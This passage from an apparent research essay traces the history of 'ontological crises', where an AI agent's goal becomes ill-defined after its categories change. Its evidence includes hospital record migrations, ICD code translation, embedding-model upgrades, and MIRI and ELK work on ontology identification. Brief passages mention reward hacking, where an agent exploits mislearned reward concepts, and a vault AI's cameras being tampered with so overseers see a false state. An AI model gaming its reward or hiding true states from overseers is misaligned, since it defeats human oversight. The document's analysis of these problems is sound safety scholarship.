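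Mixed results can also mean that the system has grouped different things under one type. If it has been treating movable blocks and fixed walls as the same type, some objects of that type will move when pushed and others won't. The system can then split the type in two, provided that the revised program still reproduces every observation so far.

OPINE-World implements utility rebinding to keep its goal up to date with these changes. It describes its current guess about the goal in English, then translates that into conditions on the objects it recognises, such as "some door is unlocked and the player is standing at it". It translates again after it receives a reward or changes its guess, and it keeps a translation only if it fits the rewards recorded so far.

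The full system raised Claude's benchmark score from 1.5% to 78.4%. The score compares the number of actions Claude needs with the number people need. With the full system, Claude finished 20 of the 25 public games. Without the table of uncertain effects, it scored 58.2% and finished 12. In several of those games, it kept repeating familiar moves and never discovered a rule it needed.

Courtis and colleagues also compared ways of organising the program on one game, giving each version the same experience. Versions that had to assign every rule to an object type predicted unseen moves worst. Some had settled on the wrong types early, when there was little evidence, and the mistake was hard to correct later. A designer who writes a goal in terms of an AI's first categories might have the same problem.

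These scores measure the system as a whole. The ablations removed the table, the English descriptions or the freedom to organise the program, but not the step that reattaches the goal, so the results don't show how often a change of categories broke the goal or how well the system repaired it. The method also depends on the world being deterministic. In a noisy world, mixed effects might come from a missing distinction or from chance.

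The categories here do change, and the goal has to be restated in new terms, but OPINE-World is looking for a goal that the game already has. If "the door is unlocked" and "the key has the right shape" both fit the past rewards, the system can try a level where they differ and see whether it gets a reward. The apple sorter could try packing an apple with burst cells and pale flesh, but it would learn nothing unless the owner had decided how to judge such an apple.

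## What deployed systems show

Hospitals, insurers and search companies have all had to replace the terms in which a working system describes the world. None of these systems was an agent with its own goal. People planned each change, decided what the system was for, and had some way to check whether a translation had worked. These cases can therefore show that practitioners meet the translation problem and build mappings between old and new terms to deal with it, but not how an agent would fare if it had to translate its own goal with nobody checking.

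### Ordinary drift in a risk score

The US Veterans Health Administration gives more than five million veterans a weekly score that ranks them by their risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the version trained on 2016 records to patients from 2016 to 2020. Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, the share who entered hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the higher false positive rate added 18,288 false alarms.

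Most of that fall occurred because the share of all veterans who entered hospital or died within 90 days also fell, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score is a percentile, so the top tenth always contains a tenth of the veterans, however healthy they are. In both years, the top tenth included about 48% of those who entered hospital or died, and 48% of 3.0% is 1.4% of all veterans, or 14% of the top tenth. The pandemic also changed how often veterans visited clinics, used telehealth and had laboratory tests, but it did not change what counted as a hospital admission.

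Retraining on fresh data can correct for much of this kind of drift. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated the use of a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it was 0.838 in 2024.

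Researchers who monitor clinical systems sometimes also count changes of meaning as drift. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI in use, has a category for workflow changes that alter the availability, timing or "semantic meaning" of data. The signs used to detect them, such as missing inputs and delays, would reveal a field that goes blank but not one that keeps its name and takes on a new meaning. American medical records have undergone both kinds of change.

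### A hospital replaces its record system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston moved its intensive-care records from the CareVue system to MetaVision. The two systems shared no item numbers. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured how this affects models that use data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die there. The study used 21,877 stays from MIMIC-III, a research database built from the hospital's records. The public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so other researchers had trained and tested their models on a mix of records from before and after the change. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years. For each year from 2003 on, they trained models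 on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

The table shows the largest fall in AUROC between the first test year and any later year. The last two models are neural networks that process measurements in time order.

| Model | Raw items | Items grouped into clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

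After the change to MetaVision, heart rates moved from item 211, which models had learned to use, to an item number that had always been blank in their training data. Most models didn't recover quickly, even when their training data began to include MetaVision records. GRU-D, which handles missing values explicitly, began to recover after about two years.

For the grouped version, Nestor and colleagues used expert knowledge to sort the 181 raw items into 68 concepts, so that items 211 and 220045, for example, both became "heart rate". The grouping removed about four fifths of the random forest's drop, and cut its drop in predicting long stays from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatic methods did worse. One matched items to a medical dictionary using their written descriptions, which helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but not the other two models.

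Hou and colleagues' method for feature spaces that change needs a period when old and new sensors both work. Nestor and colleagues needed no such period because people already knew what a heart rate was in either system. Some of their groupings required judgement, such as merging MetaVision's separate items for blood sugar measured from a finger prick, serum and whole blood into "glucose". But the hospital recorded deaths before and after the change, so anyone could test whether a grouping made the predictions worse.

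Nestor and colleagues built these models years after the change, and no patient depended on them. If a machine in the hospital had been given the goal of keeping item 211 between 60 and 100, the new record system would have left that goal undefined. This would have been about the easiest such case to repair, since any nurse could have supplied the new item number.

### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

In October 2015, the United States replaced the codes that doctors and hospitals use to report diagnoses. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, count 14,567 codes in the old system, ICD-9-CM, and 71,486 in the new one, ICD-10-CM. Only 5% of the old codes map one-to-one onto new ones. In the first month, 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes.

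Carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve at the wrist, had a single ICD-9 code, 354.0. ICD-10 began with three, for the right arm, the left arm and an unspecified arm, and later added a fourth for both. The old code doesn't record which arm was affected, so no conversion table can recover it. That information may be in the doctor's notes, so this is a missing fact, like the condition of an apple that the sorter can't see clearly.

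CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to produce translation tables called the General Equivalence Mappings, one for each direction. HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users* describes them as a dictionary that offers "acceptable translation alternatives". *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* explains that each entry has a five-digit flag. For a one-to-one entry, 00000 means an exact equivalent and 10000 an approximate one. Other flags show which codes to combine when one old code needs several new ones.

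Some codes have no counterpart. The old procedure code for an autopsy, 89.8, is marked "No Map" in CMS's *General Equivalence Mappings* because the new procedure codes contain nothing similar. Many other old codes map to new codes that map back to different old ones. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* cites a study of Illinois Medicaid records in which 36% of the diagnosis mappings were convoluted in this way or otherwise ambiguous.

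Software that pays claims needs a single translation, whereas a dictionary can leave such choices open. Organisations outside Medicare asked for a standard one-to-one table, and CMS built a separate one for reimbursement. The choice of translation therefore depended partly on its purpose.

Ellis and colleagues show how much could depend on these choices. They examined insurance claims covering an average of 22 million people a month from 2010 to 2017. Analysts usually use software that groups the tens of thousands of separate codes into broader categories. The Department of Health and Human Services uses one such system, with 127 categories, to move money between insurers according to how sick their members are. When the codes changed, 20 of those categories jumped or fell by at least 20%, as did 46 of the 282 categories in another widely used system.

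The most striking jump was in recorded heart attacks, which rose by 131.5% in the payment system but did not change meaningfully in the other system. The difference came mostly from a milder-looking kind of heart attack that lacks one characteristic sign on an electrocardiogram. The payment system began counting it as a heart attack in 2015, whereas the other system already did. In the payment system, heart attacks rose by about 1.2 per 10,000 members, while a neighbouring category for unstable angina and similar conditions fell by about 0.9. This suggests that many patients had simply moved from that category to the heart attack category.

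Diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% for a different reason. Under the old codes, a doctor might record diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and the software would not necessarily connect them. ICD-10 has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, which the payment system counts as a complication.

The heart attack case is the closest of these to the apple sorter's choice between broken cell walls and browning. Two groups of experts translated the same term differently, and no further facts about the patients would have shown which category a payment formula should use. A monitor for missing data would not have detected a problem, because the "heart attack" category still existed and contained many patients. But doctors already had a view about what counts as a heart attack, and officials could compare the payments with what patients' care cost.

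A translation can also be adequate for one purpose and poor for another. *Risk adjustment performance of Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidities* compared Canadian hospital data coded in ICD-9 and ICD-10. Two standard measures of how many other illnesses a patient has predicted deaths about equally well under both, although the recorded frequency of some individual illnesses changed. The translation could therefore be adequate for predicting deaths but not for counting cases of one of those illnesses.

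### Replacing the model behind a search engine

Many search and recommendation systems use an embedding model, which turns each document or picture into a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar items have similar vectors. The system stores these vectors in an index. When a user sends a query, the model turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the items whose vectors are closest to it.

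A new embedding model gives the same items different vectors. Google's *Embeddings*, a guide for developers, warns that the vectors from two of Google's models are "incompatible" and that anyone who upgrades must reprocess all their existing data. Both models produce vectors of 3,072 numbers by default, so a program that compared vectors from the two would run without an error and return meaningless results. A classifier trained on the old vectors would also fail without an error, as probes do when researchers move them between language models without mapping one model's representations to the other's.

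Shen, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon tried to prevent the problem while training the new model. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020), they trained models to recognise faces by having each one produce a vector and a classifier on top of it name the person. Their method, backward-compatible training, keeps the old model's classifier frozen and requires the new model's vectors to work with it as well. The new model minimises

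L(new classifier, new vectors) + λ L(old classifier, new vectors),

where L measures classification errors and λ sets how much compatibility counts. They call the second term the influence loss.

They then searched a collection of stored faces. The table shows how often a search found the right person, at a setting that allowed false matches in 1% of searches for people who weren't in the collection.

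| Model for the query | Model for the stored faces | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, with a penalty for moving away from the old vectors | Old | 0.5% |
| New, with the influence loss on the old training data | Old | 67.2% |
| New, with the influence loss on all the training data | Old | 70.7% |
| New, trained independently | New | 76.9% |

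The old model had trained on only half the people in the data. To extend the influence loss to the rest, Shen and colleagues averaged the old model's vectors for each new person and added the averages to the old classifier. This achieved 65% of the improvement that reprocessing every stored face would have given.

If the owner did reprocess the faces, a model trained for compatibility with the basic method found the right person 73.9% of the time, three percentage points less than one trained without that constraint. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) argues that such methods give up some ability to tell items apart in order to match imperfect old vectors. The basic method also failed outright in two of Shen and colleagues' tests. In one, a change to the new model's last layer prevented its vectors from containing negative numbers, and accuracy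 against the old faces fell to 17.7%.

They also tested a chain of three models, each trained to be compatible only with the one before. When queries from the third model were matched against faces stored by the first, 36.1% were correct, compared with 39.0% for queries from the second model and 22.6% for the first model alone. De Blanc's method offers no guarantee about repeated upgrades, so it's encouraging that compatibility lasted through two of them here, though the gain was smaller than after one.

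An agent could do the equivalent by rejecting or penalising any new ontology in which its old goal no longer works. This would avoid some ontological crises, but the agent would have to accept a worse model of the world. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) objects to the same trade-off in search engines, arguing that developers should be free to make a model as good as possible and leave compatibility to a separate component.

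### Adapters, and what they recover

Vejendla's component is an adapter, a small learned function that turns the new model's vector for a query into an approximation of the old model's vector, so that the system can search the old index. Like de Blanc's φ, it maps new terms to old ones. Training it requires documents encoded by both models, and Vejendla used 20,000 from databases said to contain a million items. On three sets of texts, a simple rotation of the vectors recovered 95–97% of the new model's results, and a small neural network recovered 98–99%. When the old model was a much older and simpler type, the network recovered 71.5%.

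The remaining errors occurred mostly in queries about rare people or companies and in documents on the border between two topics. A map learned from examples is least reliable where examples are scarce, as with the apple sorter and the low-enzyme cultivar.

Later results are much less favourable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested five families of adapters on 15 pairs of models. In a typical pair, the old model found 83.4% of the relevant documents and the new one 88.1%, so an adapter had to recover 94.7% of the new model's performance to match the old model. The rotation recovered 47% and the best adapter 64%, so users would have been better off keeping the old model. Adapters beat the old model in only one pair, in which both models came from the same family. The gain was 0.4 percentage points, which Zhao and colleagues considered too small to count as an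 improvement.

The papers' different measures probably don't explain their disagreement. Vejendla counted how many of the new model's own top ten results an adapter found, while Zhao and colleagues counted documents that people had judged relevant. A perfect adapter would reproduce the old model's vector for each query, and so return the old model's results. On Zhao and colleagues' ten main text pairs, even the old model's top 50 results lacked 11–29% of the new model's top ten, so a perfect adapter for those pairs could not have reached 95% by Vejendla's measure. Vejendla's pairs may have agreed more closely, but the higher figures need independent replication.

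If a system faithfully translates a new model into the old model's terms, the system can do only what the old model could, however much better the new one is. De Blanc's agent has a similar limit, because its new utilities are averages of its old ones and can't express a distinction that the old ontology lacked.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a method that doesn't translate the query. The old model picks 50 candidates from the old index, and the new model then processes and ranks them. On the same typical pair, this method came within about 0.2 percentage points of the new model's performance after the new model had processed 26% of the collection. The owner still has to process every remaining document before retiring the old index, so the method only postpones the work.

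Reprocessing works because the documents still exist, so the new model can compute new vectors from them. An agent's goal could be redefined in a similar way if its designers had kept examples of what they wanted, or could still be asked. If only a utility function written in the old terms remained, there would be no original to work from.

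## What the written record shows about independent discovery

Hospitals and search companies independently discovered that the terms a system depends on can go out of date. It is much harder to find anyone outside the institute's circle who asked what happens when the missing terms are part of a machine's own goal. Computer scientists in Edinburgh, economists who study surprise, and philosophers of science all came close to asking this question, for reasons unrelated to the institute.

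### A planner that repairs its own vocabulary

The Edinburgh group came closest, five years before de Blanc's paper. In *On Repairing Reasoning Reversals via Representational Refinements* (2006), Alan Bundy, Fiona McNeill and Chris Walton described the Ontology Repair System, which changes how a planning agent represents the world after one of its plans fails. It can revise the agent's beliefs, as many programs do, but it can also change the signature of the agent's ontology, meaning the predicates used to describe things and the arguments each predicate takes.

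Suppose an agent books travel by dealing with other programs. It represents money with a two-argument predicate, so Money(me, 220) means that it has 220 to spend. When it tries to buy a ticket for 200, the airline's program asks whether Money(me, 200, dollars) is true, and then the purchase fails. The agent expected a question about money, but with two arguments instead of three. The Ontology Repair System treats a surprising question just before a failure as a clue to what went wrong. Here it would infer that the agent's predicate lacks an argument for currency, add one, and plan again. Other repairs split a predicate into narrower ones or add a condition to a rule about when an action works.

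Bundy, McNeill and Walton reported building the system and evaluating it successfully. But the system diagnoses failed plans, so a repair counts as good if it removes the cause of the failure, which is a weaker test than whether the agent still has the same goals.

In the travel example, the goal survives because it is to hold a ticket, and money is only a means. Suppose the owner had also told the agent to keep at least 250 in reserve. After the repair, the new ontology can't interpret that instruction because it doesn't specify a currency. If the agent has £220 and a pound is worth $1.25, it meets the target in dollars ($275) but not in pounds. This is a small ontological crisis. The agent learns from the airline's question that currencies exist, but not which one the owner had in mind.

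Bundy later applied the same idea to physics. In *Towards Ontology Evolution in Physics* (2008), he and Michael Chan described patterns for repairing theories that experiments contradict. One pattern, "Where's My Stuff?", splits a quantity into a part that the measurement detects and a part that it misses. Their historical cases include dark matter and Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat, which separated heat from temperature. A gram of ice at 0°C absorbs about 334 joules as it melts but stays at 0°C. If someone had told a machine to keep the "heat" of the ice constant before Black's discovery, the discovery would have made it unclear whether the machine could let the ice melt. This question didn't come up for Bundy and Chan because they were repairing theories, which have no goals.

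This is good evidence that AI researchers would have met the difficulty without the institute. In their 2006 essay *Representation as a Fluent*, Bundy and McNeill proposed automatic changes of representation as a challenge for the next fifty years of AI. (A fluent is anything whose value can change over time.) Their repairs also resemble part of the remedy, since the repairs relate old formulas to new ones. However, this work clearly meets only the first of the three grades of convergence set out at the start. It has an agent, a goal and a changing ontology, but it doesn't address how the goal should carry over.

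### Economists and unforeseen possibilities

Standard decision theory assumes that a person has a complete list of possibilities from the start, so evidence can only make some of them more or less probable. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø dropped this assumption in "Reverse Bayesianism" (2013), where they studied how a person should revise their beliefs after discovering a possibility that was not on the list.

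Their answer is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Suppose the owner of the apple sorter thinks that a dark mark is a bruise with probability 0.6 and dirt with probability 0.4. She then learns about a fungus that leaves similar marks and gives it a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old possibilities, so the probability of a bruise falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and that of dirt to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A bruise is still 1.5 times as probable as dirt.

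If a test later ruled out the fungus, ordinary Bayesian updating would divide both numbers by 0.8 and return them to 0.6 and 0.4. Reverse Bayesianism runs that step backwards. It doesn't determine what probability the fungus should start with. A discovery can also split an old possibility, as when the owner learns that some bruises come from picking and others from transport. The probabilities of the two kinds then add up to the earlier probability of bruising.

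The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that this is not a general requirement of rationality. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now think an affair is much less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed.

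Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that before the visit you gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and an innocent friendship 0.9. You would expect such a secret visit with probability 0.72 if they were having an affair and 0.02 if they were not. After seeing the visit, you give an affair a probability of 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 0.8. The idea of a party makes a secret visit between innocent friends less surprising, so you raise 0.02 to 0.08. The probability of an affair is then 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.072), or 0.5. The odds of an affair against an innocent friendship have fallen from 4:1 to 1:1, although you have seen nothing new.

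A defender of the rule might reply that the old probabilities were mistaken because they left out an ordinary reason for the visit. Steele and Stefánsson would largely agree, which is why the example is a problem for the rule. If a new idea can change how a person interprets old evidence, the old beliefs that should stay fixed can't be clearly separated from the new ones. They accept the rule under its advocates' assumptions, but not in every case.

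The same worry applies to goals. If a new concept can justify revising old comparisons between probabilities, it may also justify revising old comparisons between outcomes. Someone who learns that chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, for example, may change her mind about some animals she had already compared. This counts against the natural wish that an agent in an ontological crisis should keep every comparison its old goal settled and add values only for what is new. De Blanc's map doesn't quite keep every old comparison, but his second requirement, that identical models should match exactly, has a similar conservative aim.

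Karni and Vierø's theory covers preferences as well as beliefs, and assumes that a discovery does not change how a person ranks gambles over outcomes she already knew about. If the owner preferred one sound apple for certain to an even chance of two, she still does after hearing about the fungus. The utilities of old outcomes therefore stay the same, apart from a possible change of scale. The utility of a new outcome comes from her preferences once she knows about it. It can lie outside the range of the old utilities, which de Blanc's averages do not allow.

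This theory avoids an ontological crisis by assuming that old outcomes always remain on the list when new ones are added, so a goal defined on them stays defined. If an outcome is entirely new, the theory relies on how much the person likes it. Economists can do this because they study people, who already have preferences or can form them, whereas an agent that can't consult its programmer has only its utility function.

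The theory is still a good example of independent work on a related problem. It grew out of economists' research on unawareness, which has its own technical literature, and appeared only two years after de Blanc's paper. It shows that people can discover the problem of having the wrong list of possibilities without any interest in AI. However, it does not address the same formal problem, since nothing in it needs translating.

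### Scientists whose models stop being correct

In the philosophy of science, Kummerfeld and Danks (2013) argue in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference* that most accounts of scientific method wrongly assume that the correct model of something stays correct.

Their simplest example is an office light. The model "the switch controls the light" is correct until the power goes out. The power was part of the context, which is everything the model leaves out, and losing it changed the relation between the switch and the light. Two studies that disagree about whether one thing causes another might therefore both be right about the time when each took place. Adding the power supply to the model helps, but the light also depends on the filament and the wiring, and no model can include everything.

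Penicillin and staphylococcus show how a category can hide such a change. For years, doctors could treat "staph" as one thing that penicillin killed. But some of the bacteria in that category were resistant, and mass production of penicillin made them more common. Penicillin became much less effective against "staph", although its effect on each kind of bacterium had not changed. A scientist who noticed this might split the category, as OPINE-World does when objects of one type respond differently to the same action.

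Kummerfeld and Danks attribute the 1992 collapse of the Canadian cod fishery partly to scientists who assumed that the relations in their models were stable. The cod population is now below 1% of its original size, and the ecosystem has changed so much that it can't recover as it used to.

Their remedy is a methodological virtue they call diligence, which means keeping errors within bounds when the correct model changes. They prove that diligence conflicts with consistency, the more familiar virtue of settling on the correct answer as data accumulate. The reason is roughly that a method that grows more certain during a long stable period will be slow to detect the end of that period, while one that stays sensitive to change will sometimes treat chance variation as change.

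This is closer to concept drift than to an ontological crisis. Kummerfeld and Danks ask what scientists should believe, and they explicitly set aside scientists' desires and goals. A fishery manager whose model of cod fails still knows that she wants there to be cod. So their paper supports the claim that other fields would discover the problem of changing models, but gives little support to the claim that those fields would connect it with goals.

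### What research agendas name

Research agendas should be a better place to look, because they list what a group thinks is missing. Soares and Fallenstein wrote MIRI's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, brought safety to the attention of many machine-learning researchers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, was a loose successor. Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues.

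| Agenda | Main topics | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Reliable agents, tolerance of designers' errors, specifying values | Ontology identification, by name |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Side effects, reward hacking, oversight, safe exploration, distributional shift | Distributional shift, and rewards that refer to abstract concepts |
| *Unsolved Problems*, 2021 | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, the safety of the systems around a model | Detecting anomalies and making models' outputs honest |
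| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Preventing misuse and misalignment | Helping overseers understand an AI's reasons |

Only MIRI's agenda gives the problem its own heading. It states the second grade of convergence as a technical problem, again with diamond as the goal. But the agenda comes from the institute itself and cites de Blanc, so it is not evidence of independent discovery.

*Concrete Problems* approaches the idea of an ontological crisis from a different direction. Its example of distributional shift is a cleaning robot that learned to clean offices and then works in a factory, where its habits may be dangerous. The robot doesn't need to change its ontology in this example. The section on reward hacking comes closer. It notes that a robot usually sees only part of what its goal concerns, and that sophisticated rewards will have to refer to abstract concepts that a network must learn. The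 network may learn these concepts incorrectly, in ways that an agent can exploit. The section doesn't discuss what happens to the reward when the network's concepts are later replaced.

It would be easy to conclude that mainstream researchers missed the problem. There are a few reasons not to put much weight on this.

MIRI chose its topics partly because others were neglecting them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted "uncrowded" problems that "normal" AI research might not solve. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because many people already worked on it. An agenda chosen this way will contain problems that other agendas lack, even if other researchers would soon have worked on them.

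The other agendas are also not independent of one another. Schulman and Steinhardt helped write both the 2016 and the 2021 papers, and Steinhardt also co-wrote the paper that introduced contrast-consistent search, which mentions discovering latent knowledge in its title. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and later *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Four agendas with overlapping authors provide less evidence than four from groups who had never met. And if Christiano already knew about ontology identification in 2016, which seems likely, its absence from the headings shows that the authors had other priorities.

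Researchers can also face a similar problem without naming it. Shah and colleagues want overseers to judge an AI's output almost as well as a person who understood all the AI's reasons for producing it. If some of those reasons use concepts that people lack, someone will have to translate them. A team that pursued this aim far enough would presumably run into ontology identification.

More specialised work in 2025 and 2026 does name the problem or a closely related one. Eisenstat's research directions for condensation and the impossibility theorems of Friedl, Ward and colleagues continue research that began in or near the institute. The Singapore Consensus, a broad statement of research priorities written in 2025 by scientists from many institutions, instead divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. This suggests that work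 on the problem has continued mainly among people who already knew about it.

Soares and Fallenstein, writing for MIRI, accept that ordinary AI research might eventually produce the theory they want. They worry that it might come too late, because engineers often build things before anyone understands them, and they think some of the theory must come first when mistakes could kill people.

Some writers compare the state of AI to that of computer chess before anyone had the right concepts. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's description of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves, published in 1950, makes Poe's argument look naive. The example is a reason not to conclude that ontological crises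 were bound to be noticed just because they now seem obvious. But it also shows that a neglected idea can be found without an organisation dedicated to finding such ideas, since Shannon did not work for one.

### What the participants say about where they got it

ELK is the strongest candidate for rediscovery inside machine learning, so it matters what its inventors already knew. Christiano and colleagues write that readers who think ELK is important should give "significant epistemic credit" to MIRI researchers, who were interested in the problem long before the ELK team was. They list three earlier discussions of ontology identification: de Blanc's paper, a MIRI report on realistic world models and the article on Arbital. All three come from MIRI or from Yudkowsky's site.

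They considered using a version of the older name, "narrow ontology identification", for their report, but chose a new term after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI. They thought the differences in focus were large enough to justify a new one, and that the new term would mean more to readers who think mainly about machine learning.

Christiano and colleagues had also studied de Blanc's remedy and found a fault it shares with the human simulator. If a thief has tampered with the SmartVault's cameras, the map that best matches how the two models behave sends the true state to the harmless one shown on screen. They add that de Blanc would probably not be surprised, since he never claimed to have a method for the worst case.

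The report's account of how Christiano became interested is different, and more favourable to convergence. He began with the worry that ordinary training by gradient descent might produce a capable agent with goals of its own. One response was imitative generalization, which would let people learn what such an agent knew without training the agent. But people who adopted the model it produced might, as in the SmartVault example, predict the sensor readings well and still not know whether a plan was dangerous. According to the report, ontology identification "emerged as the most obvious core difficulty" for this approach.

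The problem can therefore be reached from gradient descent, without mentioning an agent that changes its mind about physics. But the person who reached it that way had known MIRI's researchers for years. He worked with Yudkowsky and others on a problem in mathematical logic that came out of a MIRI workshop, and their draft on it, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, dates from 2013. If he had already met the ontology problem through them, it would have been easier to recognise when he approached it from gradient descent.

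Christiano had probably discussed ontology identification before. In a comment on *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a 2015 post about how an AI might learn human values, someone objects to treating ontology identification as a separate step. The commenter would rather see a credible strategy for "the easy goal inference problem", working out what a person wants from unlimited data about what that person does. The commenter thinks any solution to that problem would deal with ontology identification incidentally, whereas solving ontology identification would not help much with the rest of it. "The easy goal inference problem" was Christiano's own phrase, so the comment is very likely his.

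A comment on Arbital takes a similar position and uses another of his terms, "act-based". If a user asks an act-based AI to paint all the cars pink, the AI treats the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The commenter wants to reduce almost every problem on a list by Yudkowsky to "a traditional learning problem". For example, a person would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them.

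If Christiano wrote both comments, his later work is better evidence for convergence. The comments would show that he knew about MIRI's problem and expected ordinary learning to solve it, before his own attempts to make learning work led him back to it. His work would be weaker evidence if he had simply adopted MIRI's list of priorities. In hindsight, the obstacle he met is also visible in the second comment, because an AI can learn to avoid huge side effects from a person's objections only if the person can see the side effects.

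Christiano may have known about ontological crises even earlier, ten years before ELK. A reader who objected to Armstrong's 2011 ranking in a list of numbered points contrasted Armstrong's kind of agent with the one in de Blanc's paper, and so must have known the paper. That reader could have been Christiano, who was active on the forum at the time, but the argument's style is not enough to identify him. Whoever it was, the reader argued for leaving the problem to ordinary research. The reader thought that values would have to generalise well long before an AI reached an ontological crisis, and that if they did, they would almost certainly continue to do so.

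The written record before de Blanc is short and involves people close to the institute. Besides Mijic, de Blanc thanks Steve Rayhawk in his acknowledgements, another researcher connected with the institute, for criticising earlier versions. Yudkowsky had approached the subject in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long document about how to design a benevolent machine. He proposed that the machine treat its programmers' written goals as imperfect evidence of what they meant, which it could correct as it learned more. This would help in an ontological crisis by giving the original wording less authority, but Yudkowsky proposed it before this particular problem had been clearly stated.

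LessWrong's index of posts on ontological crises also includes Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary*, published in January 2009. It describes how strange and frightening even a very good future would look to people from the present, whose expectations would no longer fit. Readers added it to the index later, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the origin of de Blanc's idea.

When a field is ready for an idea, two or more people often publish it independently within a few years. Nobody outside this circle seems to have published de Blanc's problem about goals around 2011. The closest match is Karni and Vierø's theory, which leaves out the part about goals. This is some evidence against the view that the idea was about to appear anyway. It is only weak evidence that the idea wouldn't have appeared over a longer period, because few people before 2011 had any reason to think about machines that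 replace their own ontologies, and anyone who did after 2011 could read de Blanc.

### The case that others would have got there

The argument for convergence can rest on the fact that outsiders already had the parts, even if no single outsider wrote down the whole problem. Bundy, McNeill and Walton had agents that changed their own vocabulary. Karni and Vierø had rules for decision-makers whose list of possibilities grows. Medical coders and search engineers built maps from new terms to old ones because their systems stopped working without them. When Chen, Merullo and colleagues moved probes between language models, they arrived at the same matrix calculation as de Blanc's U∘φ. The only remaining step was to apply such a map to an agent's goal.

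Someone would have a practical reason to take that step once an agent had both an explicit goal and the freedom to revise its categories. OPINE-World has both, and it has to restate its goal in terms of the objects it currently recognises before it can plan. This is the best single example of engineering need leading to something like utility rebinding. But it dates from 2026, when ideas from AI safety were common among people who build agents, so it can't show what would have happened without the institute.

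I think this argument is strongest for the weakest grade, because a working system breaks when its goal refers to a term that disappears, and its owners will find out why. It is also fairly strong for the remedy, since so many groups invented maps between vocabularies. It is weaker for the formal statement in between, because none of the early independent groups needed to ask what an agent should want when its old goal doesn't determine the answer.

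### The case that they would not

The main reason for doubt is that the usual ways of building learning systems hide the problem. An engineer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning normally supplies the reward from outside. De Blanc rejected this percept-based way of avoiding ontological crises, but most engineers use it simply because that is how the software works, so they have no occasion to notice the problem it avoids.

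Fixed feature spaces have a similar effect. A network with the same inputs and labels as before keeps producing answers after an update, so no error message appears. If the network's representation of a bruise changes, the engineer sees some wrong answers. These are a consequence of the problem, but the engineer has good reason to classify them as distribution shift, reward hacking, or a lack of robustness. More labels may fix the cases anyone notices.

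When terms do go missing, a person usually steps in. Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that this was why ontology identification had not yet become a practical problem. Programmers either designed the whole representation themselves or kept control of the parameters and tested the result, and intervening by hand was easier than building a system that could manage without them. The hospital that changed its record system fits this description. Pärnpuu expected the difficulty to appear only when an agent learned something its programmers had not anticipated and so could not have prepared for.

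Pärnpuu also considers researchers who would never meet the problem because they don't want to preserve a goal. They hope to build open-ended intelligences that choose and change their own aims. He thinks even these agents need to connect their current goals with their current models to act sensibly. That seems right, but such an agent could drop a goal that no longer made sense, and its designers would not count this as a failure. Ontological crises are a problem for people who want a machine to keep doing what they meant, and a research community won't look for these crises until it cares about that.

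Language models hide the problem more completely in one way, because an assistant's instructions are in ordinary words that stay the same when a company replaces the model. Nobody has to translate "keep the customer's data private" into the new model's terms, because training is supposed to have done that already. If the new model draws the boundary of "private" slightly differently, the instruction still looks well defined.

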